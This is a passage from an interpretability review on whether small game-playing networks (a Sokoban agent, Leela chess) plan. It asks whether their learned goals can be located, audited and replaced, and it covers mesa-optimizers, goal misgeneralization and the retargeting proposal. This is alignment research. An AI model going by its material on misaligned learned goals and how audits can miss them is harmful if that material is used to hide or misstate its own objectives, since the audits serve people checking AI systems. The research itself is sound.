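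Taufeeque and colleagues also saw their network revise its plans, but they conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search. They looked for signs that it holds several plans at once and chooses the one with the highest value, but found neither simultaneous rival plans nor a readable value for each. The thinking time a level needed also did not track the number of positions that the A* algorithm would examine. They accept that the network might be searching with a different heuristic, and the failure to find search is only limited evidence that the network does not do it.

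The two teams disagree less than they appear to, because only Taufeeque and colleagues' definition requires a choice between rival plans. An agent that drafts one route, finds it blocked and repairs it would meet the other team's definition of planning but not Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search.

A simple mechanism could produce the revisions without evaluating a whole route. Suppose an arrow survives on a square only if the next square also has an arrow or is a target. A route drawn into a dead end would fade from its far end, and another could grow in its place. An observer would see a good plan replace a bad one, although the network had scored neither. The network would still head for whatever squares allow a route to survive, but it would have no evaluation function that an auditor could take out and test on imagined outcomes.

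To distinguish this from search, an experimenter would need to find two workable routes represented at the same time. If the agent is searching, lowering the predicted value of one route without erasing any of its arrows should make the agent switch to the other. The edits that impose the longer route do not test this, because they alter the shorter route directly.

A later check of Bush and colleagues' findings also did not settle whether the network searches. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how they guide its behaviour. The agents worked without web access or the original results. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. They did best at using probes to read future actions and had more trouble with causal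 interventions. They did not recover the finding that the network plans from both ends.

This replication is not fully independent, because Chung was an author of the original paper and the question itself suggested that there might be plans to find. The language models behind the agents may also have been trained on the paper, although recall alone would not explain why another system using one of the same models recovered only 6.1% of the findings. The agents' failure to recover planning from both ends may reflect their limits as researchers more than any weakness in the original finding.

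Some evidence suggests that planning is not unique to the DRC. Both teams report signs of planning in a ResNet, a network without recurrence, that plays Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found such signs in a DRC trained on a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

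## Whether look-ahead decides what the network does

A network can compute a good plan and then do something else. The argument against feature-based audits depends on this not happening, since its second premise is that the output follows from the scores a planner gives to predicted outcomes. Sandmann and colleagues tested a weaker version of this premise on Leela's policy network. Leela looks ahead, although nobody has shown that it searches, so they could check whether it plays the move its look-ahead supports.

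### Reading the policy layer by layer

In each of Leela's layers, the attention heads first move information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. After each step, the network adds the result to the existing activations and rescales the sum. The policy head, a separate output stage that produces the move probabilities, reads the activations only after the last layer.

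Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see which move the network would choose if it stopped earlier. They set the results of all later steps to zero, kept the rescaling, and fed what was left to the unchanged policy head. Some similar methods train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the cases of interest here, where an earlier layer disagrees with that output.

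One might doubt that the policy head can make sense of activations it normally never receives. But the policies it produces play recognisable chess, and they improve with depth. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

The top choice can change several times between layers. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The network's final output is the correct knight sacrifice.

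### Puzzles solved in the middle and failed at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzle database with the criteria Jenner and colleagues had used to find positions that call for look-ahead, which gave them 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct first move had been played, so the network can finish these combinations even though it doesn't choose the first move.

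Forgetting is less common in an ordinary sample. The percentages reported for a general set of 10,000 puzzles imply that about 450 are forgotten.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows how the probabilities change.

| Policy read after | Queen takes on f1 | Three other queen captures, combined | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
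| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 34.2% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 0.6% | 37.0% |

At layer 13, the winning capture is still 13 times as likely as the retreat. At the output, the capture is about a sixth as likely as the retreat, and the network gives up a forced mate for a losing position.

In the first row, the winning move is already the top choice at layer 0, where nearly all the probability is on captures by the queen. A simple bias toward captures could explain that, so a correct move at an earlier layer doesn't prove that the network calculated anything. By layer 12 the network has separated the winning capture from the other three, which is harder to explain by a bias toward captures.

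Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They used the original Leela network, which receives the current board and the seven previous positions, whereas Cruz and Jenner and colleagues had used a version fine-tuned to use only the current board. The results were much like those for solved puzzles. Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

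They counted look-ahead as present if patching that square lowered the log odds of the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

Researchers tested whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the move, using 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice at layer 13. They removed the one attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The correct move was then no longer the top choice in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights instead. The 29.9% rose to 44.4% when they also removed the matching weight in L13H3, another head that Cruz had identified.

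These figures are lower bounds, because the information may reach the first move's square by other routes. The paper states that look-ahead computes solutions which the network then overrides. The figures support a more modest claim, that this description fits a large share of forgotten puzzles. In the rest, look-ahead may have been running while a simpler rule ranked the correct move first.

### The preference for safe moves

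In the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the network abandons the correct move. In 87.3% of them, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting value at some point. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safety. Using 10,000 positions from games between computers, they measured how strongly each layer's policy favoured moves that raise the value of a Stockfish 8 concept. Early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

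This shift could merely accompany the forgetting, so they tried to reverse it. For each concept and layer, they found the direction v in which a change to the activations most increases the full network's preference for the concept. They then changed the activation vector h on every square to

h′ = h + α · L · v,

where v has length 1, L is the average length of an activation vector at that layer, and α is the strength. The best setting was the edit against countering the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting on the general set of puzzles alone. They then applied it to the forgotten puzzles outside that set, and the network solved 71.7% of them.

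This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the edit is blunt, moving every square's activations by half the length of a typical vector. With the edit, the network newly solved 519 puzzles in the general set and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where it had no earlier correct answer to restore. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive in general.

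Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this worry, that their concepts only stand in for types of move such as captures and checks. Concepts that better picked out these moves tended to give better steering. But three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

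Another experiment, in which steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, comes closer to showing an override. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. If the edit had helped mainly by producing a better solution, the gain should have appeared earlier.

The reversal also seems to happen late in the unedited network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the lens still gives the correct answer after the last attention step, which leaves only the final feed-forward step to change it. Nobody has worked out how that step changes the answer, and the hand-made Stockfish concepts are only proxies for whatever features it uses. The lens also showed forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network.

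The late layers may therefore also evaluate predicted positions and score the risky ones lower. Safety would then be part of a planner's target instead of a heuristic that competes with the planner. However, the winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of forgotten puzzles, which counts against this explanation because a planner that evaluated the end of that line would find no remaining danger.

### Whether training rewarded the safe move

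Leela's policy learned to match a tree search, so if that search neglected these sacrifices, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings from the network's training. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

So training would have corrected the network if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The final layer usually helps. It raises the median probability of the correct move from 0.469 to 0.795 in solved puzzles, but lowers it from 0.262 to 0.159 in forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe moves would have been useful in most training games, and the network appears to apply it in some positions where a safe move is wrong.

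An auditor therefore couldn't discover the preference by reading the training objective. The forgotten puzzles also don't show that the network values safety for its own sake, because it may have learned safe play only as a rule of thumb for winning. Both explanations predict the same move in these puzzles.

### When the policy and value heads disagree

Leela also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its estimated chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move the policy chooses. In the queen example, it estimates Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

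The apparent conflict between the policy and value heads comes from comparing their outputs on different boards, so it does not show that one part of the network pursues a win while another prevents it. The policy head has to identify the winning move, whereas the value head evaluates the board after that move has been played, with one move less to calculate. Before the move, the value head does not detect the win either. It gives forgotten positions an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues state that the heads do not contradict each other on the same input.

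The 21.6% is informative about what the value head computes. If it reported the best outcome within reach, as a perfect planner would, its estimate for a forgotten position should be at least as high as its estimate after the correct move, which averages 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues compared it with a different formula,

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(position after m),

which averages over the moves m that the policy π might play. This gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the actual figure. The value head's estimate therefore largely matches how the policy would play, including its mistakes. An auditor who treated it as a measure of the best available outcome would misread it.

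The value head's estimate can still be wrong. It was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search nearly always finds the correct move in these puzzles. The policy and value heads take the same final activations as input, and both underrate the winning line until its first move has been played.

The disagreement is more serious when the heads favour different outcomes, as they did at the end wall in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments. The auditor then has two candidate goals, and only the one from the policy head predicts where the agent goes.

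The value head isn't always the more accurate of the two. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined AlphaZero networks on games small enough to check every legal state. In many states, the policy chose a winning move although the value estimate predicted a loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) proposes measuring such mismatches by comparing the policy π_p with a second policy π_v that takes the value estimates into account:

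D = Σ π_p(m) · log(π_p(m) / π_v(m)).

D is zero if the two policies give every move the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. An auditor can use it to detect a mismatch but not to tell which head is right. If the auditor builds π_v by evaluating the position after each move, D may also be large in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where both heads are wrong about the original position.

For a goal audit, it matters which head controls the action. When Leela plays from a single evaluation, the policy alone chooses the move. In the full engine, the tree search uses both heads. It repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

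Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)).

P(m) is the policy's probability for the move, and Q(m) is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after it. N is the number of visits to all moves, n(m) is the number of visits to this one, and c sets how much weight the policy gets. As the search revisits a move, the second term shrinks and the value estimates matter more. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

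With the same network weights, the engine plays the correct move in none of the forgotten puzzles when it evaluates one position, in 53.7% when it can evaluate up to eight, and in 97.8% when it can evaluate up to 800.

### What each kind of audit would miss

Suppose an auditor has found Leela's look-ahead and predicts that the network will always play the move it supports. That prediction would fail on about 27% of the solved and forgotten puzzles combined. This rate covers only puzzles that were chosen to require look-ahead and in which the correct move ranked first at some layer. But the original argument holds only if the planner controls the output in every position, and here the auditor could describe the look-ahead correctly and still predict the wrong move.

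An auditor who had found only the features for safe play would make the opposite mistake and expect quiet moves, yet 26% of the puzzles the network solves in the general set involve a sacrifice. The auditor would also have no reason to expect a modest amount of search, or one edit at layer 13, to make the network play sacrifices it had previously rejected.

To predict a move, an auditor needs to find both influences and know which one will decide the move. Strong support for a move in the middle layers does not reliably predict the network's final choice. In one forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice has a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% at the output.

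## Where the goal sits in a Sokoban network that plans

Nobody has traced in detail how Leela turns a future move into a score, so researchers have to infer what it aims for from experiments on its outputs. The Sokoban network is small enough to study weight by weight, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of its planning algorithm this way in *Interpreting learned search*. They used the same trained network as in the team's 2024 paper, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Researchers can now look for the planner's target directly in the algorithm.

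Here, *target squares* means the marked squares on the board, as distinct from the planner's target.

### Channels that store future moves

The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found a meaning for 75 of them.

Most of these are *path channels*, which hold the plan. A channel for "box moves right", for example, is strongly active on each square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Twenty channels represent box movements, ten represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. A planned route appears as a trail of active squares, each pointing to the next.

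Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this by using short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the first box has crossed the square, the network transfers the second box's move from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

The other 37 channels include eight that mark the locations of objects, mainly target squares, and eight that extract the agent's next action. The remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

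To find out which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased the memory of one group at a time by replacing its activations with those the network computes from a blank state, given only the previous image of the board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

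This is strong evidence about where the plan is, but it reveals little about the goal. Target squares never move, so the network can find them again from a single image. Losing the memory in the channels that mark them should therefore do little harm, so the small drop of 10.5% does not show that those channels are unimportant.

### How routes grow, fail and compete

The network builds a route from both ends. It processes the board with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. The first kernels take the image as input. In the "right" channels, they activate squares just to the right of a box, where a route begins, and just to the left of a target square, where one ends.

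*Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments one square at a time. Some continue a route in the same direction, and others turn it by passing the activity to a channel for a different direction. The weights for going straight are larger, so the network mostly turns where it can't continue straight. Negative signals from the image and from the channels that mark target squares stop a route from running through a wall or past its destination.

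A simplified formula for one row of the board shows how the parts fit together:

r′(x) = φ(w₀·r(x) + w₁·r(x − 1) + w₂·r(x + 1) − w₃·d(x) − b(x)).

Here r(x) is the strength of the plan to push a box right from square x, and r′(x) is its value after one update. The term with w₁ extends a route forward from a box, and the term with w₂ extends one backward from a target square. d(x) is the strength of the competing plan to push down from the same square, b(x) is the signal that stops a route, and φ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The formula leaves out turns, and the real network spreads this computation over many channels.

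The same weights also prune dead ends. At a wall, the stopping signal can make r(x) negative, and the extension terms spread negative values along a route just as they spread positive ones. In one 20 × 20 level, a route grows backward from the target square, turns at one wall and runs into another. Negative activity then travels back along the route to an earlier fork, where the network switches to a different branch that leads to a solution. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall.

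They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

One of these functions chooses between routes. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. This *winner-takes-all* mechanism is the term with w₃ in the formula. The researchers tested it on a level where a box can reach its target square by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions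 to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Most of these networks also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

### What a list of features would find

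An auditor who listed this network's features would easily find the target squares. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear formula. They first used only static features, such as the positions of the agent, the boxes and the empty target squares, and then added the later moves of the agent and the boxes. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

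| Channels | Static features only | Static features and future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of target squares, boxes and agent | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| Box movements | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent movements, including next action | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| No clear meaning | 15.5% | 40.3% |

The paper's text reports static-only correlations below 20% for all channels, but its table shows higher ones for the location channels. Those channels still differ clearly from the rest. A list of static features would include the places where boxes have to go but miss most of the plan for getting them there.

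In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which find features automatically, on the network. These also found features for target squares, with and without a box on them. Single channels already represented every interpretable feature the autoencoders found about as clearly, or more clearly.

This supports the reply that targets are features, but finding a channel that marks target squares does not show what the network does with them. A network that had learned to steer boxes away from target squares might contain exactly the same channels. The squares are a destination because some kernels start routes there and others stop them there. An auditor would have to study those connections, or change the channels and see how the routes respond. The later paper's list of channels includes an informal note that removing one that marks target squares changed what happened in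 18 of 20 levels.

The location of the goal also comes from outside the network. The target squares are in different places in each level, and the network receives the image again at every layer and every tick. Its weights contain something like the pointer suggested in *Trying to isolate objectives*, in that they respond to whatever squares have the target colour. If someone moved a target square, the routes would start from the new place without any change to the weights.

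Knowing where all the target squares are doesn't tell us which one the agent will use next. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to identify the target square that would receive the next box, but its F1 score was only 54.3%. When they edited the network's state so that the probe indicated a different target square, the agent's behaviour changed to match in 4.6% of cases on average, or 13.2% by their more generous measure. A probe for the next box to move was more accurate, with an F1 score of 74.2%, but edits based on it worked in only 5.5% of cases, or 15.1% at best.

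The researchers suggest that such edits may fail because they alter one square and leave contradictory information on the others. The algorithm they later described allows another explanation. Routes grow from boxes and target squares at the same time, and the network may never choose a target square before planning a route to it. The next target square could be the one where a successful route ends. The probe would then be detecting a result of the plan, and changing that result would not change the plan. This is a conjecture, because the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

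### Why the network takes short routes

The network usually moves boxes by short routes, which training rewarded. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so six extra pushes subtract 0.6. Training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, so finishing later earned less. Suppose a level has one box left, the agent is already in position, and it can push without walking around the box. Counting the rewards for placing the box and finishing the level, a 7-step solution is worth about 8.5 and a 13-step solution about 6.5.

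Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the planner favours shorter routes without representing the length of each route. An extension kernel adds about one square to a route each time it runs, so a short route normally connects its box to its target square first. It then becomes stronger and suppresses its rivals. If both ends of a route grew by one square per update, a 7-square route would connect after four updates and a 13-square route after seven, so the shorter one would win.

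To separate length from speed, the researchers built a level where a box can reach its target square by a route of 7 steps or one of 13. They wrote both routes, nearly complete, into the network's starting state instead of letting the network find them, then varied how much of the longer route was missing.

| Squares missing from the 13-step route | Squares missing from the 7-step route | Route the network chose |
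|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 steps |
| 3 | 2 | 7 steps |

With two squares missing from each route, both routes reached the target square, but the longer one arrived with stronger activity because of the weights for going straight. The winner-takes-all mechanism then removed the shorter, 7-step route. With one more square missing, the longer route lost. A planner that compared lengths would have chosen the 7-step route both times.

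The formula for one row of the board has no term for the length of a route either. The network prefers short routes because of how quickly the kernels extend them and because the first route to connect tends to win. An auditor could therefore read every path channel correctly and still find no activation that makes the network prefer a shorter route. Testing an evaluation function on imagined outcomes, as *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* proposed, would not reveal the preference if no such function ranks routes by length.

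The preference for straight lines works in a similar way. To push a box around a corner, the agent must first walk to another side of the box, which takes at least two steps and lowers its reward by at least 0.2. Larger weights for going straight therefore save the agent steps, but they do not measure how much reward a turn loses.

This experiment used one level and an artificial starting state, so it shows that the longer route can win, but not how often it does in normal play. A long route might get a head start if, for example, the network planned a way around another box and the agent then moved that box, opening a shortcut. But the 2024 experiments suggest that the network can recover from some bad plans. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a roundabout route for four steps, and the agent switched to a shorter one when they stopped.

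The step penalty may also have influenced the network in ways unrelated to choosing routes. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about the network by its developers, points out that the penalty could make greedy play worthwhile, because acting quickly makes some levels impossible but saves steps in the others.

### What the value head adds

The output of the network's value head does depend on the length of its plan, since a longer solution incurs more step penalties. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the value head's estimate from the activations in each layer. Probes that used the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the estimate's variation. Probes that used only the average of each channel over the board explained almost as much, between 95.2% and 99.5%.

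Averaging over the board preserves the amount of activity but not its location. The researchers therefore think that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, and that this number almost determines the value. In the later paper, they suggest the value head itself probably counts active squares in the path channels.

The researchers also looked for a separate value for each plan. Probes that read one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation in the overall estimate, but the researchers found no pattern in these readings that matched the values of different plans.

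The value head gives longer plans a lower value, but an auditor who studied only the value head would be wrong to infer that the network chooses its route by comparing those values. In the experiment with the 7-step and 13-step routes, the network chose whichever route connected first, or more strongly. A plan's length can be easy to read from a network even if the network doesn't use it to choose between plans.

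The value head is also a poor guide to whether the network aims to put boxes on target squares. Suppose the agent is about to place its third box and will then need 20 more steps to place the fourth. With the rewards and discount used in training, the correct value is 5.41 just before the push and 4.65 just after it. The value falls because it counts only future reward, and the agent has now collected the reward for the third box. An auditor who took a fall in value as a sign of failure would wrongly conclude that the network aims to keep boxes off the targets.

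### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They identify its planning process as the search and its path-channel activity as the learned value function. This value function ignores the step penalty, which they consider benign because the network usually takes short routes anyway.

*Pacing outside the box* called the network a mesa-optimizer before the team knew its algorithm, when the main evidence was that the network solved more levels when given extra time to think. A commenter objected that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires internal search. The extra time might only have let the network compute more complex features of the current board. A reply in the same discussion called the network a good "candidate". The 2024 paper then expressed doubt that the network searches.

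One reason for that doubt was that rival plans had not been found in the network at the same time, but the later work did find them. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both before one suppresses the other, and both persist when the inhibition between them is removed, so the network does at least choose between plans.

It is harder to settle whether the network has a value for each plan. An experimenter cannot lower a route's value without weakening the route itself, because the same number represents each arrow and its supposed value. The researchers call the path activations analogous to a value function in the paper, and "sort of a value function" in the slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

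It is also unclear what these activations evaluate. They depend on whether a route is blocked, how soon it connects and how straight it is. This may be enough to find a workable route, but it is not the same as predicting an end state and scoring it. When both routes in the researchers' test led to the same target square, the network did not pick the one that would have earned more reward.

Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze, doesn't need to score complete paths by length. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. It can stop as soon as it reaches the exit, because no shorter path can exist. A search can therefore favour an outcome through the order in which it explores, without an evaluation function that favours that outcome. So the lack of a stored path length in the Sokoban network doesn't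 show that the network isn't searching.

A network can count as a learned optimizer even if it can pursue only a narrow range of goals, as an earlier experiment by the same research group shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes by marking dead ends and working back from them until only the path between two points remains. The network can connect any two points, which according to the post technically makes it a learned optimizer, but its range of possible goals is too limited to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

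The evidence that the Sokoban network forms plans and chooses between them is strong. The evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense is weaker, because their definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. The network represents the target squares explicitly, but the rule that boxes should go there is in its kernels, and its preference for short routes comes from how fast those kernels work. The original argument assumed that one could replace a planner's target and keep the rest of the planner. But making this network prefer longer routes would probably mean changing the weights that build its routes.

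The network's planning also weakens with distance, whereas people worry most about mesa-optimizers that stay competent in unfamiliar situations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity fades as a route gets longer, which explains why the network failed on the larger zigzag corridors. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update its state by 1.2 increased the largest corridor grid it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. But on a 40 × 40 level, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, and the network could no longer abandon a bad route.

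## Whether a learned goal can be found and replaced

Other planners might be easier to alter than the Sokoban network's. If a network keeps its target separate from its planning machinery, someone could *retarget* it by replacing the target, so that the same machinery plans toward a different one. johnswentworth proposed this as a way to align AI in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Retargeting is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of how he hopes to align AI.

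### How retargeting would work

The proposal assumes that training produces general-purpose search inside the network. *What’s General-Purpose Search* explains that people could redirect this kind of search by giving it a different goal. The proposal also assumes that the network already has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.

The second assumption relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post about the proposal, breaks this into three claims. The first is that a mind needs far less information about a distant system than a full description would contain. The second is that different minds end up keeping the same information. The third is that human minds keep it too, so everyday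 human concepts should turn up inside a trained network.

If both assumptions hold, the method has three steps:

1. Find the network's concept for the outcome that people want.
2. Find its search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that bring about that outcome.

Training can only influence a target indirectly, and the CoinRun agents show how that can go wrong. Writing the target in directly would avoid this problem by making the learned goal independent of the reward, but people would still have to choose a good target. johnswentworth wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the network repeatedly during training, while its search was still forming, so that it didn't become dangerous before they had retargeted it.

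Even if nobody wanted a different goal, successfully replacing one would help an auditor confirm which component controls it. An auditor of the conveyor-belt robot that can flip one of its switches might think that a particular component holds the target "inside", and change it to "outside". If the robot then keeps itself outside, whatever the starting positions of the switches, and still does so after someone rewires the door, the component controls which outcome the planner pursues. Changing something that merely accompanied the target would have had no effect, and damaging the planner would have caused mistakes rather than competent pursuit of the opposite outcome.

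This would confirm where the target is more directly than what it was, because an auditor could change the target without having read it correctly. To check the reading, the auditor could encode "inside" from scratch and write it over the original. If the auditor has understood the encoding, the robot's behaviour should not change.

### Heuristics tuned to the old target

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* objected that the best planners are too specialised for this to work. The example was Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. Someone could tell it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, but its rules for choosing promising moves would be no help, and neither would its table of solved endgames. (The example needs a small repair, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any. Keeping as many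 pawns as possible would do.)

A corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10 shows what goes wrong. The planner uses A*, which examines squares in order of

f(x) = g(x) + h(x),

where g(x) is the number of steps from the start to square x, and h(x) is a heuristic estimate of the steps remaining. It starts at square 5, and its destination has always been square 10, so its heuristic is h(x) = 10 − x. Someone changes the destination to square 0 but leaves the heuristic alone. Every square to the right of the start still has f = 5, while the first square to the left has f = 7. The planner examines all five squares on the right before it tries the left, and it reaches square 0 after ten checks instead of five. If it had time for only eight, it would fail, although its target was correct and its search procedure was intact.

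In chess, the possible continuations multiply with every move, so a misdirected search wastes far more work. The commenter expected good heuristics to make a planner many times faster, and compared the difference to the gap between a fast sorting algorithm and one that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

johnswentworth's answer is that a general search process can derive its heuristics from the problem. Suppose the corridor planner had used h(x) = |d − x|, where d is the destination. Changing d from 10 to 0 would then change the heuristic too, and the planner would reach square 0 in five checks. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training builds the number 10 into a network or leaves room for d. A critic in the same discussion saw no reason for it to leave room if the whole system only ever has one goal. johnswentworth replied with his argument from subproblems,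 each of which has its own target.

The Sokoban network fits both views. It can plan routes to target squares anywhere on the board because their positions varied between levels. But training always rewarded short routes, and the network's preference for them is built into its kernels. Networks in general may be easy to retarget only in the respects that varied during training. If so, the goals that matter most to an auditor could be the hardest to replace, because a network's overall goal may have stayed the same throughout training.

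The commenters also disagreed about whether a less efficient planner would be good enough. One thought that retargeted systems could pursue human values well enough despite being inefficient, if people could retarget all the relevant ones. The commenter who raised the Stockfish objection replied that even moderate competition from unmodified systems would matter. An auditor can ignore that competition but not the loss of efficiency, because a planner that has lost its heuristics may perform so badly that it appears never to have had a replaceable target.

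### Missing and vague concepts

The network might have no concept of what people want, in which case the person retargeting it would have to build one out of concepts it does have. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a modest target, that at least one human should remain alive. If the network has concepts for feathers and for walking on two legs, but not for humans, one might ask for featherless bipeds. A plucked chicken meets that description, so one adds "which are not chickens", and so on. The description becomes long unless the network shares our concepts. A planner would also be looking for the easiest way to satisfy the description, so any remaining gap would matter more than in a definition that nobody was trying to exploit.

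A vague concept could be worse, because the failure might not show at first. Training makes a concept only as precise as the task requires. Under the old wiring of the robot's door, for example, a single concept could have served for both "inside" and "exactly one switch is on". Someone who aimed the planner at that concept would see the planner behave perfectly until the wiring changed, when the concept could come to mean either one. Retargeting during training might help, since training would then keep refining the concept that the planner depends on. But developers would still need a way to tell which refinement was right, and if they could specify that, they would already have much of the definition they hoped to find inside the network.

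These difficulties remain even when engineers write the search process themselves. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* who favours retargeting considered an agent with a hand-built planner and a learned model of the world. Its builders could look through the model for a concept and assign it a high value. They would still have to decide which concepts to value, handle cases where a concept becomes unclear, and get safely through the period before the agent had learned the concepts they needed.

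The same commenter raised a problem for any audit of goals. Researchers usually find out what an activation represents by varying the input and seeing when the activation responds. This works for cheese in a maze because they can move the cheese. An agent's intentions are harder to find this way, since changing the input may not change what the agent is aiming for.

### Whether a partial understanding helps

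Another objection is that retargeting works only if the interpretability tools are very good, because understanding part of a network's search process doesn't allow anyone to retarget just that part. Other proposals can use weaker tools. In *debate*, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and one might point out that certain activations in its opponent relate to making pathogens. This would be useful evidence even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

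johnswentworth agreed that this was one of the main points in dispute. He also argued that a failure of his assumptions could sink many rival proposals, and that a network without a retargetable search might be less dangerous anyway. The second argument is the weaker one, because a collection of heuristics can competently pursue the wrong thing, as the hypothetical lunar lander that steers towards anything red does.

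A commenter suggested that developers who could read a target but not replace it could stop training when a bad one appeared, change the settings and start again. If the target became stable early, they might not need a complete training run each time. This requires less understanding than retargeting, but it lacks the check that retargeting provides on whether the developers have read the target correctly. Nothing in the procedure would reveal a mistake, and each restart would give a misread target another chance to pass.

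### A maze network redirected by one activation

The best-known experiment on replacing a goal used a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

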